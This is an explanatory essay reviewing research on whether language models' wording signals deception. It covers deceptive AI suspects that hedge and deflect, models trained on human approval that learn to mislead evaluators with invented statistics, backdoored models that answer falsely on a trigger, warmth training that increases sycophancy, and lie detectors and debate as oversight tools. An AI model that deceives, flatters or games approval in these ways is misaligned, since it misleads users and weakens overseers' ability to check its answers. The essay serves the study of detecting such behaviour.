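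If a reader has no record of a model's past accuracy, its stated odds are usually a better cue than its words, because she doesn't have to guess what a phrase means and can see small differences in confidence. She should still discount high numbers on hard questions. If she has a record, she can use it to correct either the words or the numbers, but there isn't yet a fair test of which would then be more accurate.

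Sometimes the wording doesn't change when the model goes wrong. Sánchez describes a session in which Fable 5 combined accurate tables of results with three unsupported claims about his own paper, with no obvious difference in tone. This is a single incident, but checking where the model hedged would not have helped him find those claims.

The evidence also comes mainly from short answers, whereas a letter about a bridge contains many claims and an inference from them. If a model wrote that the deck will "definitely" fail, the newspaper's editor probably won't know which model it was or whether someone had told it to argue for that conclusion, so she has no track record to check. If she can question a model herself, she will probably learn more by asking for odds and repeating the question in fresh sessions than from the word "definitely", though she would still miss a mistake the model makes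 every time.

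## How a language model's wording changes when it deceives

A model told to lie may still have the right answer available, and the conflict between that answer and the instruction could affect its wording. A model that repeats a common mistake has no such conflict, so there is no reason to expect its wording to differ from that of a correct answer.

### A suspect that answers with questions

*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detective game that visitors to an Italian science festival played over three days. The player reads about an incident, such as an insulting email from the festival's own account, and questions two AI suspects up to four times each. Both suspects run on GPT-4.1, and each has instructions to get the player to shut down the other. The innocent suspect must always tell the truth, but the guilty one can choose whether to lie.

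Players finished 415 games in Italian. The researchers compared 2,269 answers, about half from each kind of suspect.

| Average per answer | Truthful | Deceptive | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 75.1 | 70.7 | < 0.001 |
| Hedging expressions | 0.19 | 0.36 | < 0.001 |
| Answers with at least one hedge | 16.6% | 29.8% | < 0.001 |
| Question marks | 0.12 | 0.36 | < 0.001 |
| Ellipses | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.074 |

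The deceptive suspect hedged more than the truthful one and asked three times as many questions, so it sounded less sure. This contradicts the idea that deceivers sound surer and fits the older theory that liars speak cautiously to avoid incriminating themselves.

The deceptive suspect gave hedged answers 1.8 times as often as the other suspect. In the game, where one suspect in two is deceptive, a single hedged answer raises the probability of deception from 50% to 64%. If only one agent in ten were deceptive, a hedged answer would raise the probability from 10% to 17%.

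Players identified the deceptive suspect in 235 of the 415 games (56.6%), slightly better than guessing. Always accusing the suspect that used fewer words would have been right in 60.8% of games. A simple statistical classifier that used word counts, hedges, question marks and ellipses was right in 75.6%, relying most on question marks and least on word counts. The comparison is a little unfair to the players, since the classifier learned from hundreds of games with known culprits and most players had no such training. Still, many players looked for evidence outside the suspects' wording. They asked about specific facts of the case in 43% of games and accused a suspect directly in 37%, but neither tactic was associated with better results.

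The prompts probably produced some of these differences. In all three of the game's stories, the guilty suspect had instructions to "divert" when the player asked about the crime, and answering with a question is an obvious way to do that. The innocent suspect had instructions to explain anything it left out, which takes more words. A guilty suspect with instructions to give bold, detailed alibis might have hedged less than the innocent one.

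The hedge count is also flawed because its word list includes the Italian for "could". A suspect who suggests that a hacker could have sent the email counts as hedging, even if its own alibi is firm. The researchers labelled answers by the suspect's role rather than by whether each answer was true, so some answers labelled deceptive are honest. They also warn that the p-values are only indicative, because answers from the same game aren't independent.

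### "Some experts" and "local officials"

*Beyond Belief* (2026) reports a different kind of vagueness in texts that two models wrote when prompted for misinformation on five topics. These texts contained phrases such as "some experts", "local officials" and "in recent months" 0.90 to 1.68 times per paragraph, depending on the topic and model. Texts that the models wrote on the same topics from neutral prompts contained none. Words in the misinformation also tended to be shorter, by 0.18 to 1.08 letters on average.

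Phrases like "some experts" make a claim harder to check, because a reader can call an engineer named in a letter but can't call unnamed experts. A model that invents an event has no real engineer to name, and an invented name would be easy to expose.

Comparing false texts with neutral ones can't show how well a cue would identify false news reports, even if the cue never appears in the neutral texts. Honest reporters often write "local officials", while a neutral summary of a topic may have no reason to mention officials. A useful likelihood ratio would have to come from honest and false texts of the same kind, such as two news reports about the same bridge.

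### Reported belief and commitment

Suppose a model has learned that the Mill Road bridge opened in 1934, and someone tells it to say 1931. It might write a confident paragraph arguing for 1931 but, if asked, give that date only a 5% chance of being right. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Confidently Deceptive* by asking models two separate questions about each of their answers. Reported belief is the model's rating of how likely its answer is to be correct. Commitment is its rating of how firmly it could defend the answer if challenged, whether or not the answer is true.

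The model picks one of ten categories for each, from "Almost certainly incorrect" to "Almost certainly correct" for belief, and from "Barely defensible" to "Fully committed defense" for commitment. The researchers convert these to numbers from 0.05 to 0.95 and calculate

gap = commitment − reported belief

In one scenario, Qwen3-32B played a seller of counterfeit luxury goods who had to convince customers that the goods were genuine. It suggested describing how luxurious the product looked without naming a brand. It rated its commitment at 0.75 and its belief at 0.05, a gap of 0.70.

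The researchers used three sets of test items. ThoughtCrime has 100 ethical dilemmas with two options each. The 300 scenarios from DeceptionBench give the model a motive to mislead, and the 334 items from MASK test whether it will contradict known facts or write disinformation. Some prompts asked for a false answer, while others, including a neutral one, did not. Another model, GPT-5-Nano, classified each answer as deceptive or not, using both the answer and the reasoning behind it.

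The table shows the results for the neutral prompt on the two benchmarks where models often deceived without an instruction to give false answers.

| Benchmark and model | Belief, non-deceptive answers | Belief, deceptive answers | Gap, non-deceptive answers | Gap, deceptive answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeceptionBench, Qwen3-32B | 0.81 | 0.35 | −0.07 | +0.21 |
| DeceptionBench, GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.80 | 0.58 | −0.17 | +0.03 |
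| DeceptionBench, DeepSeek-R1 | 0.88 | 0.48 | −0.14 | +0.02 |
| DeceptionBench, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.76 | 0.78 | −0.17 | −0.12 |
| DeceptionBench, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.93 | 0.89 | −0.04 | −0.11 |
| MASK, Qwen3-32B | 0.71 | 0.26 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| MASK, GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.75 | 0.26 | −0.11 | +0.31 |
| MASK, DeepSeek-R1 | 0.84 | 0.21 | −0.15 | +0.25 |
| MASK, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.80 | 0.67 | −0.17 | −0.04 |
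| MASK, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.92 | 0.57 | −0.09 | +0.02 |

For Qwen, GLM and DeepSeek-R1, commitment was lower than belief when answers were non-deceptive and higher than belief when they were deceptive, though the gap for GLM and DeepSeek-R1 was tiny on DeceptionBench. The results for GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash are inconclusive because each average for their deceptive answers is based on only 7 to 27 answers.

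A model can show a positive gap even when it is less committed to its deceptions than to its honest answers. Qwen's average commitment on DeceptionBench was 0.74 for non-deceptive answers and 0.56 for deceptive ones. The gap became positive because belief fell much further than commitment did.

When the prompt asked for a false answer that seemed honest, the average gap ranged from 0.29 to 0.47 for Qwen, GLM and GPT-OSS on all three benchmarks. When it also asked for maximum certainty, the gap grew to between 0.48 and 0.80. That prompt told the model to "report the highest confidence category you can justify", so the higher commitment ratings are partly due to models following instructions. Belief ratings stayed very low, which is more surprising because a model could have applied the same instruction to them.

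Training can also raise commitment. The researchers trained Qwen to choose the unethical option in about 22,000 dilemmas, then repeated the DeceptionBench scenarios under the neutral prompt. In scenarios where both the original and the trained model deceived, the share of answers in the top two commitment categories rose from 5% to 40%. Across all answers, average reported belief didn't change.

### What readers can see of this

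Reported belief and commitment are self-reports, not features of the prose, so someone who reads the counterfeiter's advertisement sees neither rating. Asad and colleagues point out that a belief rating doesn't establish what a model internally believes, and that a commitment rating doesn't show whether the model would keep its answer if challenged.

Student volunteers rated how confident 231 answers sounded. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.32 with the models' commitment, so commitment accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in the ratings.

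The same volunteers judged which answers were deceptive after seeing both the model's reasoning and its answers. The deceptive answers sounded about as confident as the others (7.44 compared with 7.85 on a ten-point scale). This is the study's most direct evidence on style, and it does not support the idea that a confident tone signals deception.

Commitment was more closely related to how persuasive people found deceptive answers. When volunteers compared two deceptive answers to the same prompt, they picked the one with higher commitment as more likely to influence them 37 times out of 47 (78.7%; the paper gives 78%). The true rate could be anywhere from 64% to 89%. One answer in each pair came from the original Qwen and the other from the version trained on unethical choices. Their answers may also differ in length, tone or the reasons they give, so the result doesn't show that commitment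 itself swayed anyone.

### Reported belief as a lie detector

A developer can ask a model for its belief rating, which readers can't see, and treat a low rating as a warning. Asad and colleagues measured how well this works using AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random deceptive answer as more suspicious than a random non-deceptive one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

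| Model, neutral prompt | Low belief, DeceptionBench | Low belief, MASK | Low commitment, DeceptionBench | Low commitment, MASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

The best of these results is 0.884, which the paper's abstract gives as 0.89. If the ratings followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC could be converted to a standardised difference with

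AUROC = Φ(g/√2)

so 0.884 means a g of about 1.7, and the formula Φ(g/2) then gives an accuracy of 80%. GLM's 0.72 on DeceptionBench would give 66%. At 80% accuracy for both kinds of answer, a warning would raise the probability of deception from 10% to 31%.

The highest figure in the study, 0.99, comes from ThoughtCrime and combines answers to all the prompts. At most 1% of answers to these dilemmas were deceptive under the neutral prompt, compared with 64% to 100% under the prompts that asked for falsehoods. A score that only identified which prompt the model had received would therefore do almost as well.

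To test whether models were just repeating the instruction to be wrong, the researchers showed each model its own answer in a fresh session, without the original instructions. Qwen and GPT-OSS still rated their deceptive answers on ThoughtCrime at an average belief of about 0.05. Under the neutral prompt on the other two benchmarks, Qwen and GLM rated deceptive answers between 0.16 and 0.56, and non-deceptive ones between 0.77 and 0.81.

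The fresh session shows that the model's low belief in an answer doesn't depend on the instruction. But the model judges whether the answer is right from what it knows about the subject, as a human fact-checker would, rather than from the answer's style. An editor could ask a model the same question about a letter, whoever wrote it.

A model's ratings of its own belief can't expose a false answer that it doesn't doubt. Asad and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to answer yes/no questions falsely whenever a message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name. One of them, a version of Qwen2.5-72B, rated its belief in its false answers at 0.87 on average and in its correct ones at 0.89, so its ratings distinguished the two no better than guessing. Ratings worked better for five other combinations of model and trigger, with AUROCs of up to 0.85. The models'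 reasoning usually treated the falsehoods as true, so these misleading answers aren't clear cases of deception.

The labels also limit the main results. GPT-5-Nano's judgements agreed well with the human volunteers', but three newer models agreed with it on only 70% to 82% of a sample of answers. The researchers also did not test models that had been trained to give misleading belief ratings.

### People and a model rewriting the same stories

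The evidence so far compares a deceptive model with an honest one, but *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) compares a model, Llama 3.3, with people. Both rewrote short personal stories, trying to make true ones seem false and false ones seem true without changing their meaning. The analysis covers 223 stories rewritten by people and 278 by the model.

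When the language model tried to make a true story seem false, it used more words about thinking, and its score for sensory detail relative to those words fell by 3.0. When it tried to make a false story seem true, it used fewer words about thinking, and the score rose by 0.8. Theories of human lying predict changes in these directions.

Llama made much the same changes whether it was trying to make true stories seem false (the score rose by 2.6) or false stories seem true (it rose by 2.3). It used fewer words about thinking in both cases. Its sentences also became much more complex, by seven to nine school grades on a standard readability formula, compared with two to four for the people.

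Such rewriting can also mislead automated lie detectors, so their verdicts deserve less trust when a model may have reworded the text.

This evidence covers only one model, Llama, which was editing other people's stories rather than lying itself. But it gives a reason not to apply cues from human lies to text that a model has written or polished. If models commonly edit as Llama did, a letter about the Mill Road bridge may gain sensory detail when a model polishes it, whether or not its writer was ever on the towpath.

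### Vagueness is the nearest thing to a common cue

The deceptive suspects hedged and deflected questions, and the misinformation cited unnamed experts, which are both ways of avoiding statements that someone could check. No other cue appears in more than one of these studies. The deceptive suspects gave shorter answers and the misinformation used shorter words, but answer length and word length are different measurements. Llama's rewritten stories became more complex whether they were meant to seem true or false.

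Vagueness isn't a general sign of deception by models either. Models that had to win political arguments with facts, or defend wrong quiz answers, often made false claims that a reader could check. Specific claims can expose a suspect under questioning but make an advocate more persuasive, so the same model may be vague in one role and precise in the other. A reader who doesn't know which role a model was playing can't tell whether vagueness or precision is suspicious.

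### From instructed to unprompted deception

Researchers tell models to lie because this gives them plenty of examples with known labels. But an instruction to deceive can also determine the style, as the word "divert" probably did in the detective game. Researchers then can't tell which features come from deceiving and which come from obeying the rest of the prompt.

The belief ratings allow a rough comparison of deception with and without an instruction to deceive. When the prompt asked for false answers, the average belief Qwen, GLM and GPT-OSS gave their deceptive answers was between 0.05 and 0.12. Without that request, the averages for Qwen, GLM and DeepSeek-R1 were between 0.21 and 0.58. The signal was in the same direction but weaker, so a detector tested only on instructed lies will probably look better than it is. Asad and colleagues cite a similar result from Cooney, Africa and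 Irving (2026). Detectors that use a model's internal activity or its word probabilities performed substantially worse on models trained to lie than on models told to lie.

Even the answers that Asad and colleagues call "emergent" deception weren't entirely unprompted. The counterfeit scenario includes the question of how the seller will make customers believe the product is authentic, which is close to a request for deception. The belief rating in this scenario is also hard to interpret, because a plan for an advertisement is neither true nor false. A rating of "Almost certainly incorrect" may mean that the model was rating the plan as morally wrong.

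Researchers can therefore reasonably use instructed deception to test whether a model will admit doubts about what it wrote, as long as they expect a weaker signal when the model lies without being told to, but it is a poor way to study the style of those uninstructed lies. None of these studies counted hedges, deflecting questions or references to unnamed experts in such lies, so there is no good evidence yet on whether they sound vague, confident or like the model's honest answers.

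## What rewards for persuading do to the signal

The deceptive models' style came partly from their instructions, but rewards can also affect style. Someone who writes to a newspaper wants the council to act, an adviser wants clients to follow his advice, and many developers train language models on how highly people rate their answers. If sounding certain helps to persuade, all of these rewards encourage it, whether or not the speaker knows anything. Confidence can then stop being a useful sign of knowledge, even if it is one among people with nothing to gain.

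Suppose half the people who write to a newspaper about bridges are experts. Experts sound certain in 80% of their letters and non-experts in 40%, so certainty has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of expertise. If a letter sounds certain, a reader should raise the probability that its writer is an expert from 50% to 67%, and if it sounds hesitant, lower it to 25%. Then the non-experts notice that the council responds to letters that sound certain, and they start to sound certain 80% of the time too. The ratio falls to 1, and readers can no longer use certainty to judge whether a writer is an expert.

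Experts lose too, although they write as before, because sounding certain no longer makes readers trust them more. The cue weakens well before everyone has copied it. If half the non-experts change their style, 60% of non-experts' letters sound certain and the ratio falls to 1.33. A certain letter should then raise the estimate to only 57%, but a reader who learned the old ratio will still put it at 67%.

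### What could keep certainty honest

Non-experts have less reason to copy the experts if certainty costs them more, and it can, because they are wrong more often. For illustration, let sounding certain be worth 1 point to a writer, and let a certain claim cost 5 points if it is wrong and readers find out. Then

average gain = 1 − 5 × (chance of being wrong) × (chance that readers find out)

Suppose experts are wrong 10% of the time and non-experts 50%, and that a speaker gains 1 point for sounding certain but loses 5 if readers discover an error. If readers discover every error, an expert who sounds certain gains 0.5 points on average and a non-expert loses 1.5, so certainty remains a good cue to expertise. If readers discover only 30% of errors, the non-expert gains 0.25 points and has a reason to sound certain too. A larger penalty would deter non-experts again, but when readers discover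 every error, a penalty above 10 points gives even experts a reason to hedge.

People who are caught misleading readers are also believed less later, which adds to the penalty unless they write to the newspaper only once. An opponent makes getting caught more likely, because she gains by exposing errors that a busy reader would miss.

### Advisers with and without a known record

Some evidence suggests that audiences do impose this kind of penalty. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) had college students judge testimony in two experiments and found that an error can damage a confident witness's credibility more than a hesitant one's. The students seemed to care whether a witness's confidence matched her knowledge, and a witness who hedges has partly warned listeners that she may be wrong.

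Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, looked for the same effect when people could win money for accuracy. In their first study, 184 participants guessed strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. A fictional adviser, who had supposedly seen a full-body picture, then gave an estimate, and participants could revise their own. Confident advisers claimed to be 95% sure on average, and hesitant ones 30%. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either always right or always wrong, and participants learned the true weight each time.

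The confident adviser who was always wrong received the lowest average credibility rating, 2.23, compared with 2.84 for the hesitant adviser who was always wrong. Among accurate advisers, confidence raised the rating from 3.67 to 4.00. But Sah and colleagues also measured how far people followed the advice:

persuasion = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, hears 170 and settles on 165 scores 0.75. Accurate advisers averaged 0.84 and inaccurate ones 0.54, and confidence made no clear difference to either average. Inaccurate advisers who were confident therefore lost more credibility than those who were less confident, but not detectably more influence. That is a weaker deterrent for someone who only wants people to act on his advice.

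The second study had 377 participants. Some again learned for free how accurate the adviser had been, some never learned, and some could pay to find out.

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Persuasion by confident advisers | Persuasion by hesitant advisers | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 | No |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Available at a price | 0.77 | 0.54 | Yes |

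Without feedback, confident advisers were more persuasive whether they were right or wrong. Participants rated a confident, accurate adviser as less credible when they couldn't check his record (3.54) than when they could (4.41), but he persuaded them about equally in both cases (0.89 and 0.84). People who say they have doubts about a confident stranger may therefore follow him anyway.

When participants had to pay for feedback, an adviser's confidence also made them less likely to check the advice. Those with a hesitant adviser bought feedback on 32% of the photographs, and those with a confident adviser on 13%. If readers treated letter writers the same way, writers who sounded certain would be less likely to be caught. In the points example, a non-expert with a 13% chance of being caught would gain almost 0.7 points.

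People who didn't buy feedback followed confident advisers much more than hesitant ones (0.83 against 0.42), while those who bought it followed both equally. But participants chose whether to buy, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Feedback was also expensive, costing one lottery ticket when each photograph could earn at most two.

Sah and colleagues invented the advisers, so their experiments show how audiences treat confidence but not whether real advisers hedge more when they expect someone to check. An adviser who is wrong five times in a row is also easier to catch than most. Feedback seems to matter just as much when the adviser is an AI system. Jones and colleagues found that a consistently wrong model lost influence only if participants learned the right answers.

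Audiences differ in the style they reward. In research by Palmeira and Heath, less reflective people took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while more reflective people doubted very confident forecasters. The pattern held for financial advice, product performance and sports results. A forecaster could seem more expert by lowering his average confidence, as long as it varied more between predictions. But moderate and varied confidence are just as easy to fake as certainty. A forecaster who knows nothing could toss a coin to choose between "certainly" and "perhaps", and people could find out only by checking his past results.

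### Training a model on approval

Developers often train language models using reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and training favours answers that this model scores highly. If raters like some wrong answers, training will favour those too.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether such training improves answers or only makes them look better. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its choices, and another to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to check each answer against the passage, or ten minutes to test each program. The last two columns of the table cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

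| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general user preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. For programming, there were too few ratings to learn from, so Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. They chose this reward because people checking code in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

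Training for approval can therefore make approval worse evidence that an answer is right. The reward was probably the cause, because when the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their remaining errors misled people far less often. Careless evaluation is an unlikely explanation, because evaluators spent the full three minutes on answers from before and after training, and slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

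The question-answering model already invented evidence before training, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, it invented more convincing evidence, including statistics that one evaluator gave as a reason for agreeing. Before training, it also tended to contradict itself when it was wrong, and in one case it began by defending answer A and ended by defending B. The trained model argued more consistently, and its logical errors were harder to spot. Wen and colleagues didn't count hedges, words of certainty or emotional words, but the changes they describe made false arguments more coherent, which a writer could do in plain prose.

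The researchers also tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had an AUROC of 0.993 on a model that others had trained to write flawed code when given a trigger, but it did little better than guessing on the models trained for approval.

These models had about 7 billion parameters and are long obsolete, so the effects may differ in size in current models. Hackenburg and colleagues later found effects in the same direction in Llama models, which became more persuasive and slightly less accurate when a persuasion predictor chose their replies.

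### Training a model to sound warm

Training can also target a style directly. The 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher) reported that models trained to be warmer became less accurate. The later version in *Nature*, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), has the same main result and a stronger control.

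The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real chatbot conversations to be more empathetic, informal and validating, while keeping the content the same. They then trained five models to imitate the warmer replies. This training raised the chance of a wrong answer by an average of 7.4 percentage points on questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is hard to reconcile with that average. The gap in error rates between the warm and original models grew to 11 points when users stated a false belief, and to about 12 when they expressed sadness.

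The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length hardly changed the result. To check whether any retraining would have done the same damage, the researchers also trained models (two in the preprint, three in the *Nature* version) on "cold" versions of the replies, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.

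The study by Ibrahim and colleagues is good evidence that changing a model's style can change how often it is right, even when the training examples are meant to differ only in style. They suggest that people who are being warm often avoid contradicting each other, so a model that learns to write like them may also learn to agree. However, the study tested warmth rather than vividness or confidence, and the training rewarded imitation, not persuasion.

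This makes warmth a weak cue to error for someone comparing models. Suppose a reader sees equal numbers of answers from an original model that is wrong 20% of the time and from its warm version, which is wrong 27.4% of the time. Warm answers then make up 58% of the wrong answers and 48% of the right ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2.

### Adding an opponent

Rewarding persuasion can have the opposite effect when someone is arguing the other side. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science fiction stories that the judges hadn't read. In a debate, two copies of a model read the story and defended different answers over three rounds. In the other format, called consultancy, one copy defended a single answer, which was wrong half the time, while the judge questioned it. In both formats, the models could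 quote the story, and software marked whether each quotation was genuine.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy | No help |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Language models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive, mainly by having them write up to 32 versions of an argument and keeping the one another model rated most convincing, regardless of which answer was right. When language models judged, their verdicts became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did.

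Debate benefited because persuasive debaters improved more when defending the right answer than the wrong one. The researchers measured this with ratings like those of chess players. If having the right answer is worth A rating points, then

chance that the right answer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−A/400))

When two copies of one model debate, this chance is also the judge's accuracy. An accuracy of 76% corresponds to an advantage of about 200 points. With an advantage of zero, the judge would do no better than guessing.

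Wen and colleagues used questions from the same dataset as Khan and colleagues, and one of their rewards came from judgements that Khan and colleagues had collected. On similar questions, answers became more misleading when one model argued for approval, while verdicts became more accurate when two models competed for it. The studies also differed in other ways, since Wen and colleagues let evaluators read the passage and used training that altered the model itself. The comparison between debate and consultancy has fewer such differences because both used the same models and questions.

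Like the opponent, the quotations were a safeguard. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and left only arguments, accuracy fell in both formats. Accuracy was higher with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, so the debaters' own words helped the wrong side. As in the earlier example, genuine quotations are hard to fake, while an explanation of what they mean is easy to make up. The more persuasive debaters also used more genuine quotations, so selection partly rewarded evidence.

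Other conditions may have helped too. The judges could follow the reasoning and lacked only the story, and judges who couldn't follow it might do worse. Khan and colleagues warn that training had inclined their models towards honesty. They also capped the length of arguments, because the language-model judges preferred longer arguments even when those were worse.

An opponent helps the judge less if they don't rebut the other side. When forceful falsehoods beat neutral explanations of the truth in Agarwal and Khanna's experiment, the judge had no rebuttals or verified quotations to go by. Jones and colleagues suggest that the advantage of true arguments may shrink as AI systems become more persuasive. Their advisers had no opponents, so this would match the results for consultants and wouldn't contradict those for debate.

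### Penalising vivid or confident wording

A developer worried about style could lower a model's reward whenever it writes vividly or sounds certain. None of the training experiments above did this, so the likely effects have to be inferred from related evidence.

A penalty on confidence could remove a useful cue. The editor who checked 200 answers about local history found errors in 40% of those the model had hedged and 10% of the others. If training made the model hedge every answer, the same 35 answers would be wrong, but the wording would no longer help her decide which to check. The nearest evidence comes from prompting. Liu and Cohan found that a prompt known to make confidence wording more natural to readers also made it less informative about the model's internal confidence. Penalising "definitely" in training might or might not have a similar effect.

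A penalty on vividness would also fall on honest arguments. If 10% of arguments mislead, and 80% of both honest and misleading arguments are vivid, the penalty would affect 720 honest arguments and 80 misleading ones in every 1,000. The effect could be worse if only honest developers applied the penalty. If the share of honest arguments that are vivid then fell to 20% while propagandists carried on as before, vividness would become a sign of a misleading argument, with a likelihood ratio of 4. The penalty would have created the correlation it assumed, and propagandists would keep whatever persuasive advantage vividness has.

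The cold models are the closest test of this burden. Removing emotional language didn't generally make them less accurate, which is mildly reassuring. But Ibrahim and colleagues measured errors, not whether readers found the true answers less convincing or harder to tell from false ones. Their cold style was also "direct", so it may have contained fewer hedges, and the results can't show what happens when training discourages confidence.

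There is better evidence that plainly worded falsehoods would survive a penalty on emotional style, though neither of the relevant experiments tested one. Wen and colleagues' model misled people with invented statistics and consistent reasoning, and models told to win political arguments did so with large numbers of factual claims, many of them false. If a developer penalised emotional words but still rewarded approval, the falsehoods that earned the most reward would be plain ones that raters believed, and training might produce more of them.

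A penalty that applied only to confident errors would avoid some of these problems. In the points example, certainty stays informative because non-experts lose more points for it than experts do, whereas a flat penalty for sounding certain would take the same number from both. The Brier score applies this principle to stated odds, and the models that Wen and colleagues rewarded for correctness show that a better reward can help. But someone has to know which answers are wrong. A developer can check a quiz answer or a program, but may not be able to check a forecast that the Mill Road bridge will fail within ten years until long after the model has gone out of use.
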